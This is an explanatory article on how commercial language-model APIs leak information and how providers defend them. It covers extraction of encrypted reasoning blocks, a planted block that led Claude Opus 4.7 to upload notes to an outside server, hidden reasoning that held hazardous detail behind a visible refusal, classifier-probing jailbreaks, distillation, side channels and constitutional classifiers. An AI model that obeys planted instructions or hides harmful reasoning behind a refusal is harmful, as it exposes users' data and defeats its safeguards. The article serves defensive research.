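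Of the 704 private items recovered from real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have remained in a block after the user removed them from the visible text. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause. The model would reread the conversation in its hidden reasoning and repeat the secrets it needed to remove. The user could then publish a transcript that looked clean but listed those secrets in one of its blocks.

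Portable blocks could also carry hidden instructions into another person's session. In one demonstration, a shared research run contained a planted block, with nothing in the visible text to alert the user. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the run, it uploaded its notes to an outside server.

Panfilov and colleagues also report that hidden reasoning can contain hazardous information even when the visible answer refuses a harmful request. In their published example, which is fairly mild, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about the weaknesses that car thieves exploit, while its visible answer only advised manufacturers on how to make cars harder to steal. This single demonstration doesn't show how often models do this or whether they would do it on more dangerous subjects.

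The researchers could not check the recovered text word for word, because only the companies have the originals. Their method relied on a model's random choice of words, which could introduce mistakes. On 120 programming problems, they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the API had reported, and the two were close in most cases. This makes it unlikely that the text was only a summary, but it is weak evidence that the wording was exact. The private data may be better evidence, because 640 of the 704 items also appeared in the visible conversations, which would be hard to explain if the recovered text were mostly invented.

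The researchers informed the model providers before publishing. They say every provider acknowledged the report and the same attacks then stopped working. In August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce their main extraction results, which they attribute to the providers' changes.

### Refusals that stop at the answer

Training a model to refuse in its visible answers doesn't stop it from reasoning about the harmful request first. In the prefill experiments, some open-weight models reasoned in harmful detail and then refused. Developers have reason not to penalize harmful content in the written reasoning, since the model might learn to leave it out without behaving any better, and the reasoning would then be less useful for monitoring.

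With a commercial API, the encryption therefore keeps callers from reading harmful reasoning that refusal training doesn't cover. If outsiders can read the blocks, a test of visible answers will underestimate how much harmful information the model gives away. A safety classifier that screens only the answer has the same weakness, because it could approve a harmless answer while the block sent to the caller contains harmful information.

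### The least protected model in the family

Providers also train models not to reveal their reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most protection of this kind. But when several models can use the same block, an attacker can choose the one with the weakest protection. Suppose a company's best model reveals hidden reasoning in 0.1% of attempts and its cheapest model does so in 50%. If both accept the same block, an attacker can send it to the cheapest model and succeed in about half of attempts. Lowering the best model's rate to 0.01% through further training would not change this.

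Monitoring the best model more closely wouldn't solve this either, because attackers would try to extract its reasoning through other models. An attacker who took blocks from public transcripts wouldn't need to use the best model at all. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to pay close attention to their oldest and least capable models, which can undermine the safeguards of the newest ones. The risk comes mainly from letting weaker models read blocks from stronger ones, since an attacker gains much less when a well-protected model reads an older model's blocks.

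### Anthropic's check on earlier messages

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers, describes new rules of the same name for thinking blocks, under which the API checks that a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request returns an error. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and the model then answers without that reasoning.

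Each block depends on everything before it in the conversation. If a developer corrects a typo in the fifth message, the blocks after it fail the check, while those before it still pass. A change to the system prompt affects every block.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages and added a separate limit on which accounts can use a block.

| Model | Accounts subject to the check on earlier messages | Do blocks work only in the account that made them? |
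|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. The account limit lets linked accounts, such as those within one parent organization, use each other's blocks. If a request contains a block from an unlinked account, the API drops the block without returning an error. Anthropic intends this to protect people who share or leak a transcript and to make it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban, two problems that Panfilov and colleagues had described.

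Anthropic's developer documentation, which has the same title as the customer article, *Preserved thinking*, lists which models can read each other's reasoning blocks. Every Claude model can read blocks from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and their predecessors, but the models in that group can read only blocks from within it. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. After a refusal, none of the fallback models Anthropic allows can read the reasoning of the model that refused.

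These rules mostly stop reasoning from being passed from stronger models to weaker ones. The older models still accept one another's blocks, so they need other protections, such as refusal training and classifiers that look for distillation.

The check protects the reasoning but doesn't verify the visible conversation, so a caller who drops the thinking blocks can still edit the history, including the model's earlier answers.

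### The cost to developers

Many applications edit their conversations for ordinary reasons. A coding agent may replace old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long, a practice called compaction. Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason customers will have to change their software. Other programs insert reminders into earlier turns or change the list of tools partway through a task.

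Anthropic offers replacements for some of these edits. Its compaction feature summarizes older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word, and another feature lets developers add or remove tools without rewriting earlier turns. Both were still in beta when Anthropic published the guidance. Dropping blocks avoids the error but can significantly increase output tokens, and therefore the bill, so Anthropic recommends it only as a temporary solution. Users of Anthropic products such as Claude Code don't have to change anything.

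Removing private data has also become harder. A developer who deletes a password from a conversation must also delete every thinking block after the password first appears, since the model may have repeated it in its reasoning. The model then has to continue without that reasoning, but the public transcripts show the risk of cleaning only the visible text.

Developers who leave their histories unchanged get lower costs and faster responses in return, because the API can more often reuse work it has already done on the start of a conversation.

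### Distillation as the stated reason

Anthropic says it made the change to protect against distillation, and that large campaigns to extract Claude's reasoning often edit the earlier part of a conversation. Such campaigns can use thousands of fake accounts. The company argues that models trained on the stolen reasoning can gain new capabilities but not the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

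Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers that supports the first half of this argument. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 prompts. The model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test when it learned from the answers alone, and 76.0% when it also learned from approximate reconstructions of the reasoning. The researchers built those reconstructions from visible answers and summaries, so hiding the exact reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

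The second half of the argument is plausible, though this experiment didn't test it. Safety classifiers run on the provider's servers, and a collection of reasoning about programming or chemistry may contain few refusals for a new model to learn. The company that makes the copy could do its own safety training, but a company willing to use thousands of fake accounts may not be careful about safety. The restrictions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models, though Anthropic doesn't mention this as a reason for the change.

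On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gave an equivalent range, a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller if some distillers found less visible methods. The check on earlier messages probably explains only part of the drop, because Anthropic also uses classifiers and other restrictions.

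### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI found real attackers doing something similar, and described the attacks in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The earliest activity it observed was in the first week of July, about when Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests. The attackers obtained the reasoning by manipulating the models through ordinary interactions, without breaking the encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations, so stronger encryption alone would not have stopped them.

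With the release of GPT-6.2 on 17 November, OpenAI's API began automatically dropping the reasoning that follows a message if the caller later edits that message. OpenAI's changelog mentions the change without giving a reason. Three days later, the company published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which treats distillation as a safety issue and describes defences that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, includes the new handling of edits among these defences. Classifiers also check the arguments of tool calls for leaked reasoning before the caller receives them.

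Anthropic returns an error by default, which can break an application but makes the problem obvious. OpenAI's approach lets the application keep running, but a developer might not notice that the model has lost some of its earlier reasoning.

According to O'Shei, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If these are rates per attempt, a distiller would need about 270 times as many attempts to collect the same amount of reasoning, and would be much easier to detect. The improvement helps less against someone who wants only one secret. If attempts are independent, a 0.2% success rate gives about an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

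OpenAI's safety argument is more specific than Anthropic's. In OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries, which suggests that summaries reveal less than the full text. These tasks are closer than a mathematics test to the danger that both companies describe, because skills that help defenders find weaknesses in software can also help attackers. O’Shei objects to the secrecy because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and may need to read them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

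OpenAI's guide also says that models can reuse reasoning only from their own family, so GPT-5.6 models can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5. In July, Panfilov and colleagues had found that GPT-5.6 models accepted reasoning blocks from all the earlier generations they tested. But the largest and smallest GPT-5.6 models can still use each other's reasoning, so the smallest model's resistance to extraction still matters for the whole family.

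Less is public about Google's response. Panfilov and colleagues say that Google acknowledged their report and that they could no longer attack its models in the same way, but they don't describe what Google changed.

### What a model has to read

None of these checks can hide the reasoning from the model that uses it, because the provider's software has to decrypt a block before the model can continue from it. The model might then repeat the contents in its answer. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best, and warn users not to assume that secrets in a block are safe.

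One proposed defense is for providers to keep the reasoning on their own servers and give callers only a random identifier. A published transcript would then contain no reasoning to recover, but the provider would have to store more data, and the model could still reveal the reasoning in conversation.

A provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn. The model would have to work some things out again, but there would be nothing left to send back or steal. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 did part of this by default. They ignored reasoning from earlier turns even when the caller returned it. The GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, use that reasoning unless the developer tells them not to.

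## Refusal notices, timing and caches

Providers give callers logprobs and thinking blocks on purpose. Running the service also reveals other information, such as whether a filter stopped a request, how long a reply took and how many bytes crossed the network. Some of these signals reach the paying customer, while others reach strangers who use the same API or the same Wi-Fi network as the user.

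### Refusal notices as feedback

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists five policy areas that can appear in a refusal notice from one of the company's recent models: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms.

Honest developers need this information because classifiers make mistakes. According to the guide, harmless security work, useful life sciences research and ordinary machine learning can all trigger a refusal. A notice lets a laboratory's software explain the problem to its user or send the request to another model, whereas an empty answer might be treated as a technical fault. On most of these models, the API can also reroute the request automatically, choosing the second model according to the policy area.

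Earlier notices gave less detail. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, written when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were current, warned developers that refusals came with no message, so they had to write their own. Anthropic's help article *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explained that the filters screened for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals have the same stop reason, but the category now given with a refusal shows developers which classifier acted.

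The same feedback also helps someone probing the classifier. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but twenty of them could in principle distinguish 2^20 possibilities, or about a million. Naming the policy area in the notice probably adds little, since people who probe a biology classifier already know what they asked about. Removing the notice wouldn't hide much, because the caller could still see whether an answer arrived.

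UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated attack defeated classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI using only feedback on whether each input was blocked. The institute concludes that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many requests and use several layers of defence, because improving classifiers that judge one exchange at a time may not be enough. Both companies have added protections against the attack. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned.

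Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the model has written nothing. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where Anthropic measures few false alarms, but not to cybersecurity or general harms. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so 100,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost only $160. Rate limits, which count every refusal, and account bans are probably stronger deterrents.

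### Filters that reveal what they protect

Cryptographers have known for decades that an error message can undermine otherwise secure encryption. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues found similar problems in the parts that developers add around a model, including parts meant to protect privacy.

One such part is a memorization filter, which stops a model from repeating its training data word for word. If the filter works perfectly, any long passage the model produces can't be in the training data, so the filter reveals what the data contains. The researchers used this to estimate when GitHub had collected the training data for Copilot, its coding assistant. With the filter on, Copilot could still reproduce all the code they tested from after October 2021, which suggests collection ended around then.

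In a simulation, researchers added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the list of text that a filter would block. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 to 380,000 queries per key. The three small GPT-Neo models they used had not been trained on the keys, so the keys could only have leaked through the filter.

Cleaning the training data can leak information too. Developers often remove duplicates because models are more likely to memorize repeated text. But if one person's record causes the removal of many similar ones, its effect on the finished model becomes larger and easier to detect. This can break differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. If D and D′ are data sets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results, the guarantee is

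P(S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(S | D′) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for exceptions, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Debenedetti and colleagues trained image classifiers with this guarantee after removing duplicates, and measured an actual ε of at least 7.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,800. The guarantee covered only training, and the leak came from removing duplicates beforehand. The researchers deliberately created a worst case by planting 256 near-copies of the target image. They still recommend removing duplicates, because keeping them is a greater risk to privacy.

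Their most relevant result for API providers concerns a filter that compares each new query with recent queries from all users. This helps catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts, but it also makes one user's result depend on what others have sent. In a test with 2,000 images, the researchers identified without error the 1,000 that other users had already submitted. A separate filter for each user would prevent this leak, but attackers could then avoid detection by opening more accounts.

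UK AISI's advice to monitor patterns across traffic could create the same conflict. The leak arises when the service immediately treats one customer differently because of another customer's request. A provider could reduce this leak by using the combined data to investigate accounts rather than to reject individual requests immediately.

When a second model takes over after a refusal, Anthropic's API keeps a record of this for about an hour so that it can send later turns straight to that model. It keeps separate records for each organization, and stores a code computed from the conversation instead of the text. If organizations had a common set of records, one of them might be able to find out that another's conversation had triggered a refusal.

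### Three leaks that mainly affect privacy

The next three leaks mainly threaten users' privacy, not safety training, because none of them makes a model more willing to answer a harmful request. They are included here because researchers have measured how well several defences against them work. Two also involve a different kind of attacker from the paying customer considered so far.

| Signal | Who can observe it | What it can reveal |
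|---|---|---|
| Timing of a streamed reply | Someone who can watch the user's network traffic | The topic or language of a conversation |
| Delay before the reply starts | Another customer of the same API | Whether someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning |
| Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Someone who can watch the user's network traffic | Whether a conversation is about a chosen topic |

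The network observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and doesn't need to break the encryption.

### Response timing

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready. Many services use methods that produce easy text faster than hard text, so the timing can reveal more about an answer than its length.

One of these methods is speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and then supplies the next token itself. If the small model drafts k tokens and each has an independent probability a of passing the check, the average number of tokens produced per round is

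1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model yields an average of about 4.1 tokens when a, the chance that each drafted token is accepted, is 0.9, and about 1.9 when a is 0.5. Predictable text would therefore arrive about twice as fast.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found a difference of this size in a commercial model. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. A later preview answered easy requests 10% faster than hard ones, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered them twice as fast. OpenAI had not said which method it used, but the speed clearly depended on the content.

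The researchers then tested what a network observer could learn. On open-source systems, they could tell medical conversations from programming ones 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after several exchanges. On the ChatGPT website, they used packet sizes as well as timing and were right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o after a single message, compared with 50% for guessing. They also correctly identified a reply's language from ten options about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

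These tests had only a few possible answers, while a real observer would face conversations on every subject. The timing patterns can also become outdated. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Attacks on two Claude models worked throughout the month.

Random word choice doesn't reliably hide the pattern. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer tried to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. At a temperature of 1, the success rate ranged from 24% to 99.6% across four kinds of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing.

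Carlini and Nasr recommend sending tokens at a constant rate. If no token is ready, the service sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds added less than 10% to traffic and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Kocher objected that repeated measurements can average away random delays, but this doesn't work against a constant schedule. An observer could still see when the messages stop and estimate the length of the answer.

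The researchers told OpenAI about the problem in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. OpenAI has since documented a fix that addresses packet sizes but not timing.

### Shared prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as a system prompt or a document, so providers save the results of processing that text in a cache. When a new prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the saved results and the reply starts sooner.

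Prompt caching is harmless if customers can reuse only their own prompts. If all customers share the cache, an unusually quick reply suggests that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker can detect this by timing their own requests, without seeing anyone else's traffic.

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by comparing response times for prompts that should and should not have been in a cache. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. For the chat models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, customers shared a cache only within their own organization, as OpenAI and Anthropic had stated in their documentation.

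The test prompts were about 5,000 tokens long. Detection became less reliable with shorter prompts and eventually fell to chance, so a short private message is less exposed than a long document. Gu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time but could not do it in practice. A single wrong token ruins the match, and sending a guess can put that guess in the cache. They think the risk may be higher for standard forms in which only a few personal details are unknown.

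The test also showed that OpenAI's embedding model has a decoder-only design, like chat models. OpenAI had not made this public. The cache reused the beginning of a prompt when the ending was different, which is possible only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones.

Separate caches for each user prevent the privacy leak completely. They should also keep most of the savings, since different people rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could instead delay replies that use the cache until they take as long as the others, which would still save computing time, but customers would lose the faster replies. DeepSeek keeps a cache for each user and reports how many tokens came from it, which shows that this information is harmless when it concerns only the customer's own requests.

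After the researchers disclosed their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the cache sharing in its embedding model before the paper came out. Caches shared within an organization still carry some risk, because an employee might learn something about an executive's prompts. A company can avoid this by setting up separate organizations for different groups of staff.

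### Sizes of encrypted packets

Web traffic normally travels under TLS, an encryption standard that hides the content of each message but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + constant

If the constant is 100 bytes, a five-letter token produces a 105-byte message and a ten-letter token produces a 110-byte message. A service that streams one token at a time therefore reveals the length of each token. In 2024, other researchers used these lengths to reconstruct parts of answers, and the network company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding.

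*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted traffic could reveal the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognize the topic from the traffic and tested them on held-out wordings. The score, which combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds and the share of its alarms that are correct, ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100% for Mistral Large. It was at least 98% on 13 models.

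The paper also estimates what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, it projects that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. If r is the share of target conversations found and f is the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, the proportion of correct alarms is

r / (r + 10,000 × f)

Because there are so many other conversations, even a tiny false-alarm rate f matters, and the test was too small to measure one that low. For four models, the projected proportion of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test questions would produce that drop. Even if a test of that size produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1 in 780, in which case only about 1.5% of alarms would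 be correct at r = 20%. The claim of perfect precision is therefore not well established, although the leak itself is. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account, also states that the volume and variety of the data limit these projections, but it still describes the threat as practical.

### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds text of varying length to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes in fake messages. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, which the researchers chose because it was especially hard to protect.

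| Defence | Attack score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Padding hides packet sizes but not timing, and the attack had scored up to 81.8% using timing alone on Microsoft's version of this model. Packet injection affects both sizes and timing but typically doubles or triples the traffic. In simulations with several other models, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. Batching worked less consistently on real services. The attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which already sent about four tokens at a time.

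Combining tokens can also fail if an observer can still count them. When Carlini and Nasr attacked Claude 3 Opus using timing alone, they could tell two requests apart only 60% of the time, partly because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. They then used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet contained, and their success rate rose to 100%. Padding and batching may therefore work better together, since padding makes it harder to count the tokens in a batch.

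McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI adds a field of random characters to each streamed message, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar padding. By Microsoft's own assessment, its version reduces the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

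OpenAI's padding is on by default, which protects users whose developers don't know about the problem. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for programmers, developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and the API.

Microsoft advises users who are worried about the leak to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that doesn't stream. Without streaming, an observer can no longer see individual tokens, but can still measure the reply's total size and how long it takes to arrive. Researchers had already shown in 2024 that the total time can reveal, for example, which language a model is translating into.

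## Restricting, adding noise and monitoring

Providers have removed or restricted some of these features, as Anthropic did with prefilling. They have also obscured the information that some features leak, as OpenAI did when it padded its streamed messages. They rely on monitoring how customers use the features that remain. No single method suits every feature, because a defense that reduces a leak may do nothing about a feature that changes the model's behavior.

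### Five questions about a feature

A provider deciding what to do about a feature can start with these questions:

- Does it give away information, or does it let the caller change what the model does?
- How much can a caller get from one request?
- Does sending more requests add to that?
- Can the provider see the misuse in its own records?
- What would honest customers lose without the feature?

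Logprobs reveal up to a few hundred bits of information per token, and each new prompt reveals more. Misuse is mainly visible in the number of requests. Carlini and colleagues put the number needed to find a model's width at under 2 million for OpenAI's ada and under 40 million for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing logprobs would take confidence scores away from honest customers, so it makes sense to first consider limiting the use of logprobs and making them less exact.

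Prefilling is a control feature, and one request can produce a complete harmful answer, so limits on volume do little to prevent misuse. The provider can see the misuse, since both the caller's words and the model's answer pass through its servers. If prefilling is removed, honest customers can use structured outputs for much of what they did with it. These facts favor removing the feature or checking the answers.

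### How much one reply can carry

A reply that can take N different forms carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A notice that tells the caller only whether a filter blocked a request therefore carries at most 1 bit. Twenty logprobs stored at 16 bits each carry at most

20 × 16 = 320 bits

for every token of the answer, not counting the names of the tokens. An answer of 500 tokens could carry up to 160,000 bits, and a caller who got only yes-or-no replies would need at least 160,000 of them to receive that much.

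Real logprobs carry less information than this ceiling, partly because a few thousand hidden numbers determine all of them. But it is useful to a defender because it applies to every attack on the feature, including unpublished ones.

Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate how much logit bias leaks without logprobs. If the caller can bias at most 300 tokens and sees only which token comes out, each reply leaks about log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits by their count. By their formula, an attacker needs at least 3.0 requests per score to recover the scores to 18 binary digits, and their best method needed 3.7. With five logprobs per reply, they needed a quarter of a request per score.

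Withholding logprobs made each score take about 15 times as many requests, and an attacker can't reduce that number much under the same assumptions. One of these, which the researchers call unrealistic, is that the scores are evenly spread and unrelated to each other.

### Independent noise and fixed noise

Suppose a provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a logprob and draws new noise for every reply. If a caller averages n replies to the same request, the noise shrinks to

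0.5 / √n

so 100 replies reduce it to 0.05. Kocher made the same objection to random delays. To keep the error at 0.5 after 100 replies, the provider would have to start with noise of 5, which would typically make a reported probability about 150 times too high or too low.

Independent noise also hurts honest customers more than attackers, because an honest customer usually asks once, while a patient attacker could average most of the error away by repeating the query. If a model gives a label a probability of 60%, noise of 0.5 could easily change the reported figure to 36% or 99%. A program that sends uncertain cases to a human would then often send the wrong ones.

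Fixed noise solves the averaging problem. The provider can compute the noise from the prompt and a secret key, so the same request always gets the same error, and 100 replies reveal no more than one. Honest customers still lose as much accuracy as before. Fixed noise is also less effective at protecting a property that all prompts share, such as the model's width, than at protecting one prompt's scores, because each new prompt has different noise and adds some evidence.

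Carlini and colleagues simulated adding fixed noise to the scores of GPT-2, ada and babbage, and measured how much error this caused in the copied last layer. They say more noise makes copying harder but also makes the scores less useful, and they call the experiments preliminary.

### Rounding, shorter lists and query limits

Rounding usually does less harm to honest customers. If a provider rounds logprobs to the nearest 0.1, a probability of 60% comes out as 61%, and every probability stays within about 5% of its true value. A logprob between 0 and −20 can then take only 201 values, so each one carries at most 7.7 bits and a list of twenty carries about 153 instead of 320. Rounding would also work for the training loss that a fine-tuning service reports.

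Rounding a model's weights doesn't hide the model's width, because rounding doesn't change the shape of the last layer. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of LLaMA 7B at 8 bits and then at 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and recovered the same width with the same number of requests.

A shorter list lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 320 bits for 20 values to 80 for five and 16 for one. Customers who sort text into a few categories would hardly notice a limit of five, but those with many categories would. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a short list is not enough when logit bias affects the reported numbers. Even with a single logprob per reply and only two permitted bias values, they could recover each score with one request, though with about 6 bits of precision instead of 23.

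A query limit caps how much information one account can extract. If each reply reveals b bits and an account may send R requests, that account can learn at most R × b bits. Suppose a secret takes 10,000 bits to describe and each reply reveals one bit. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, an attacker using one account would need at least ten days to extract the secret. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would need to send only ten requests from each, far below the limit. Honest customers with large batch jobs would reach the limit before that attacker did.

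Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit, on the number of logit-bias requests for any one prompt. If each reply contains five scores, a limit of about 820 requests per prompt would keep a caller from telling whether a model has a width of 4,096 or less. With 20 scores per reply, the limit would have to be about 205. The provider couldn't base the limit on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal it. The provider would also have to store every user's requests and count them together, or an attacker could evade the limit by opening more accounts.

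The team assessed several other defences too:

| Defence | Effect on the 2024 attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Customers lose a way to steer word choice |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | Customers can ban words but not favor them |
| Allow logit bias or logprobs, but not both in one request | Makes it about ten times more expensive | Customers can't combine the two |
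| Add noise to the scores | Makes the copied layer less accurate | The scores become less useful |
| Limit logit-bias requests per prompt | Hides widths up to a chosen size | The provider must track requests across all users |
| Add a nonlinear step before the scores | Removes the pattern that reveals the width | The last layer becomes far larger |
| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | The scores change slightly |
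| Detect suspicious requests | Could stop it | Attackers have often beaten earlier detectors |

The nonlinear step would take the most resources because its final matrix would need more entries than the square of the vocabulary size, or over 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. Adding false dimensions takes far fewer resources, and the researchers used them to make GPT-2 Small, which has an official width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024. This protects a commercial secret by misleading outsiders, but it doesn't prevent harmful answers.

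### Why control features need other defences

A provider can make the information from a leak feature less exact before it leaves the server, but a control feature has no such number to adjust, because the caller's input has already changed the answer by then. The provider could instead apply the input only some of the time, but this would mainly hurt honest customers. If a service randomly ignored half of all prefills, an attacker who tried five times would have a 97% chance that at least one took effect, while a program that relied on prefilling an opening brace would fail half the time.

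Query limits help only against attacks that need many tries. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, limiting an attacker to 50 tries instead of 1,000 lowers the chance of at least one harmful answer from 63% to about 5%. If a prefill works 90% of the time, the attacker will probably succeed before reaching the limit.

Removing a control is the surest defence, and a provider can do so while leaving its field in the API. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a request on Amazon's cloud service must either set the temperature to 1.0, set top-p to 0.99, or leave both out. Older software that sends one of these values will still run, but the caller can no longer choose a different value. A provider can also keep a feature off its new models, as OpenAI has done with fine-tuning.

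Binding suits material that the provider creates and the caller sends back, such as thinking blocks, because it blocks reuse elsewhere without disrupting ordinary use. It can't protect a system prompt or a prefill, because the caller wrote that text.

For control features that customers can't do without, such as the system prompt, the provider can check the output. This helps because a classifier can look for the same harmful content whether a prefill, an output format or a fine-tuned model produced it.

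### Classifiers on requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which has one classifier for requests and another for answers. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes example requests and answers for each category, and automated tools add translations, paraphrases and known styles of attack. The classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate new training data.

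The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through. This matters for services that stream their replies, because they can't take back text that the customer has already seen.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a dangerous subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, built for practical use, blocked more than 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

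Testers found a fault in the surrounding software that let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole service as well as the classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty. That jailbreak may come from a different test, since the 2025 paper attributes its only apparent universal jailbreak to the software fault.

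Attackers could exploit the older design because one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an exchange classifier that checks both together. They then reduced the computation it needs in two steps and compared four systems. A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

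| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' requests | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
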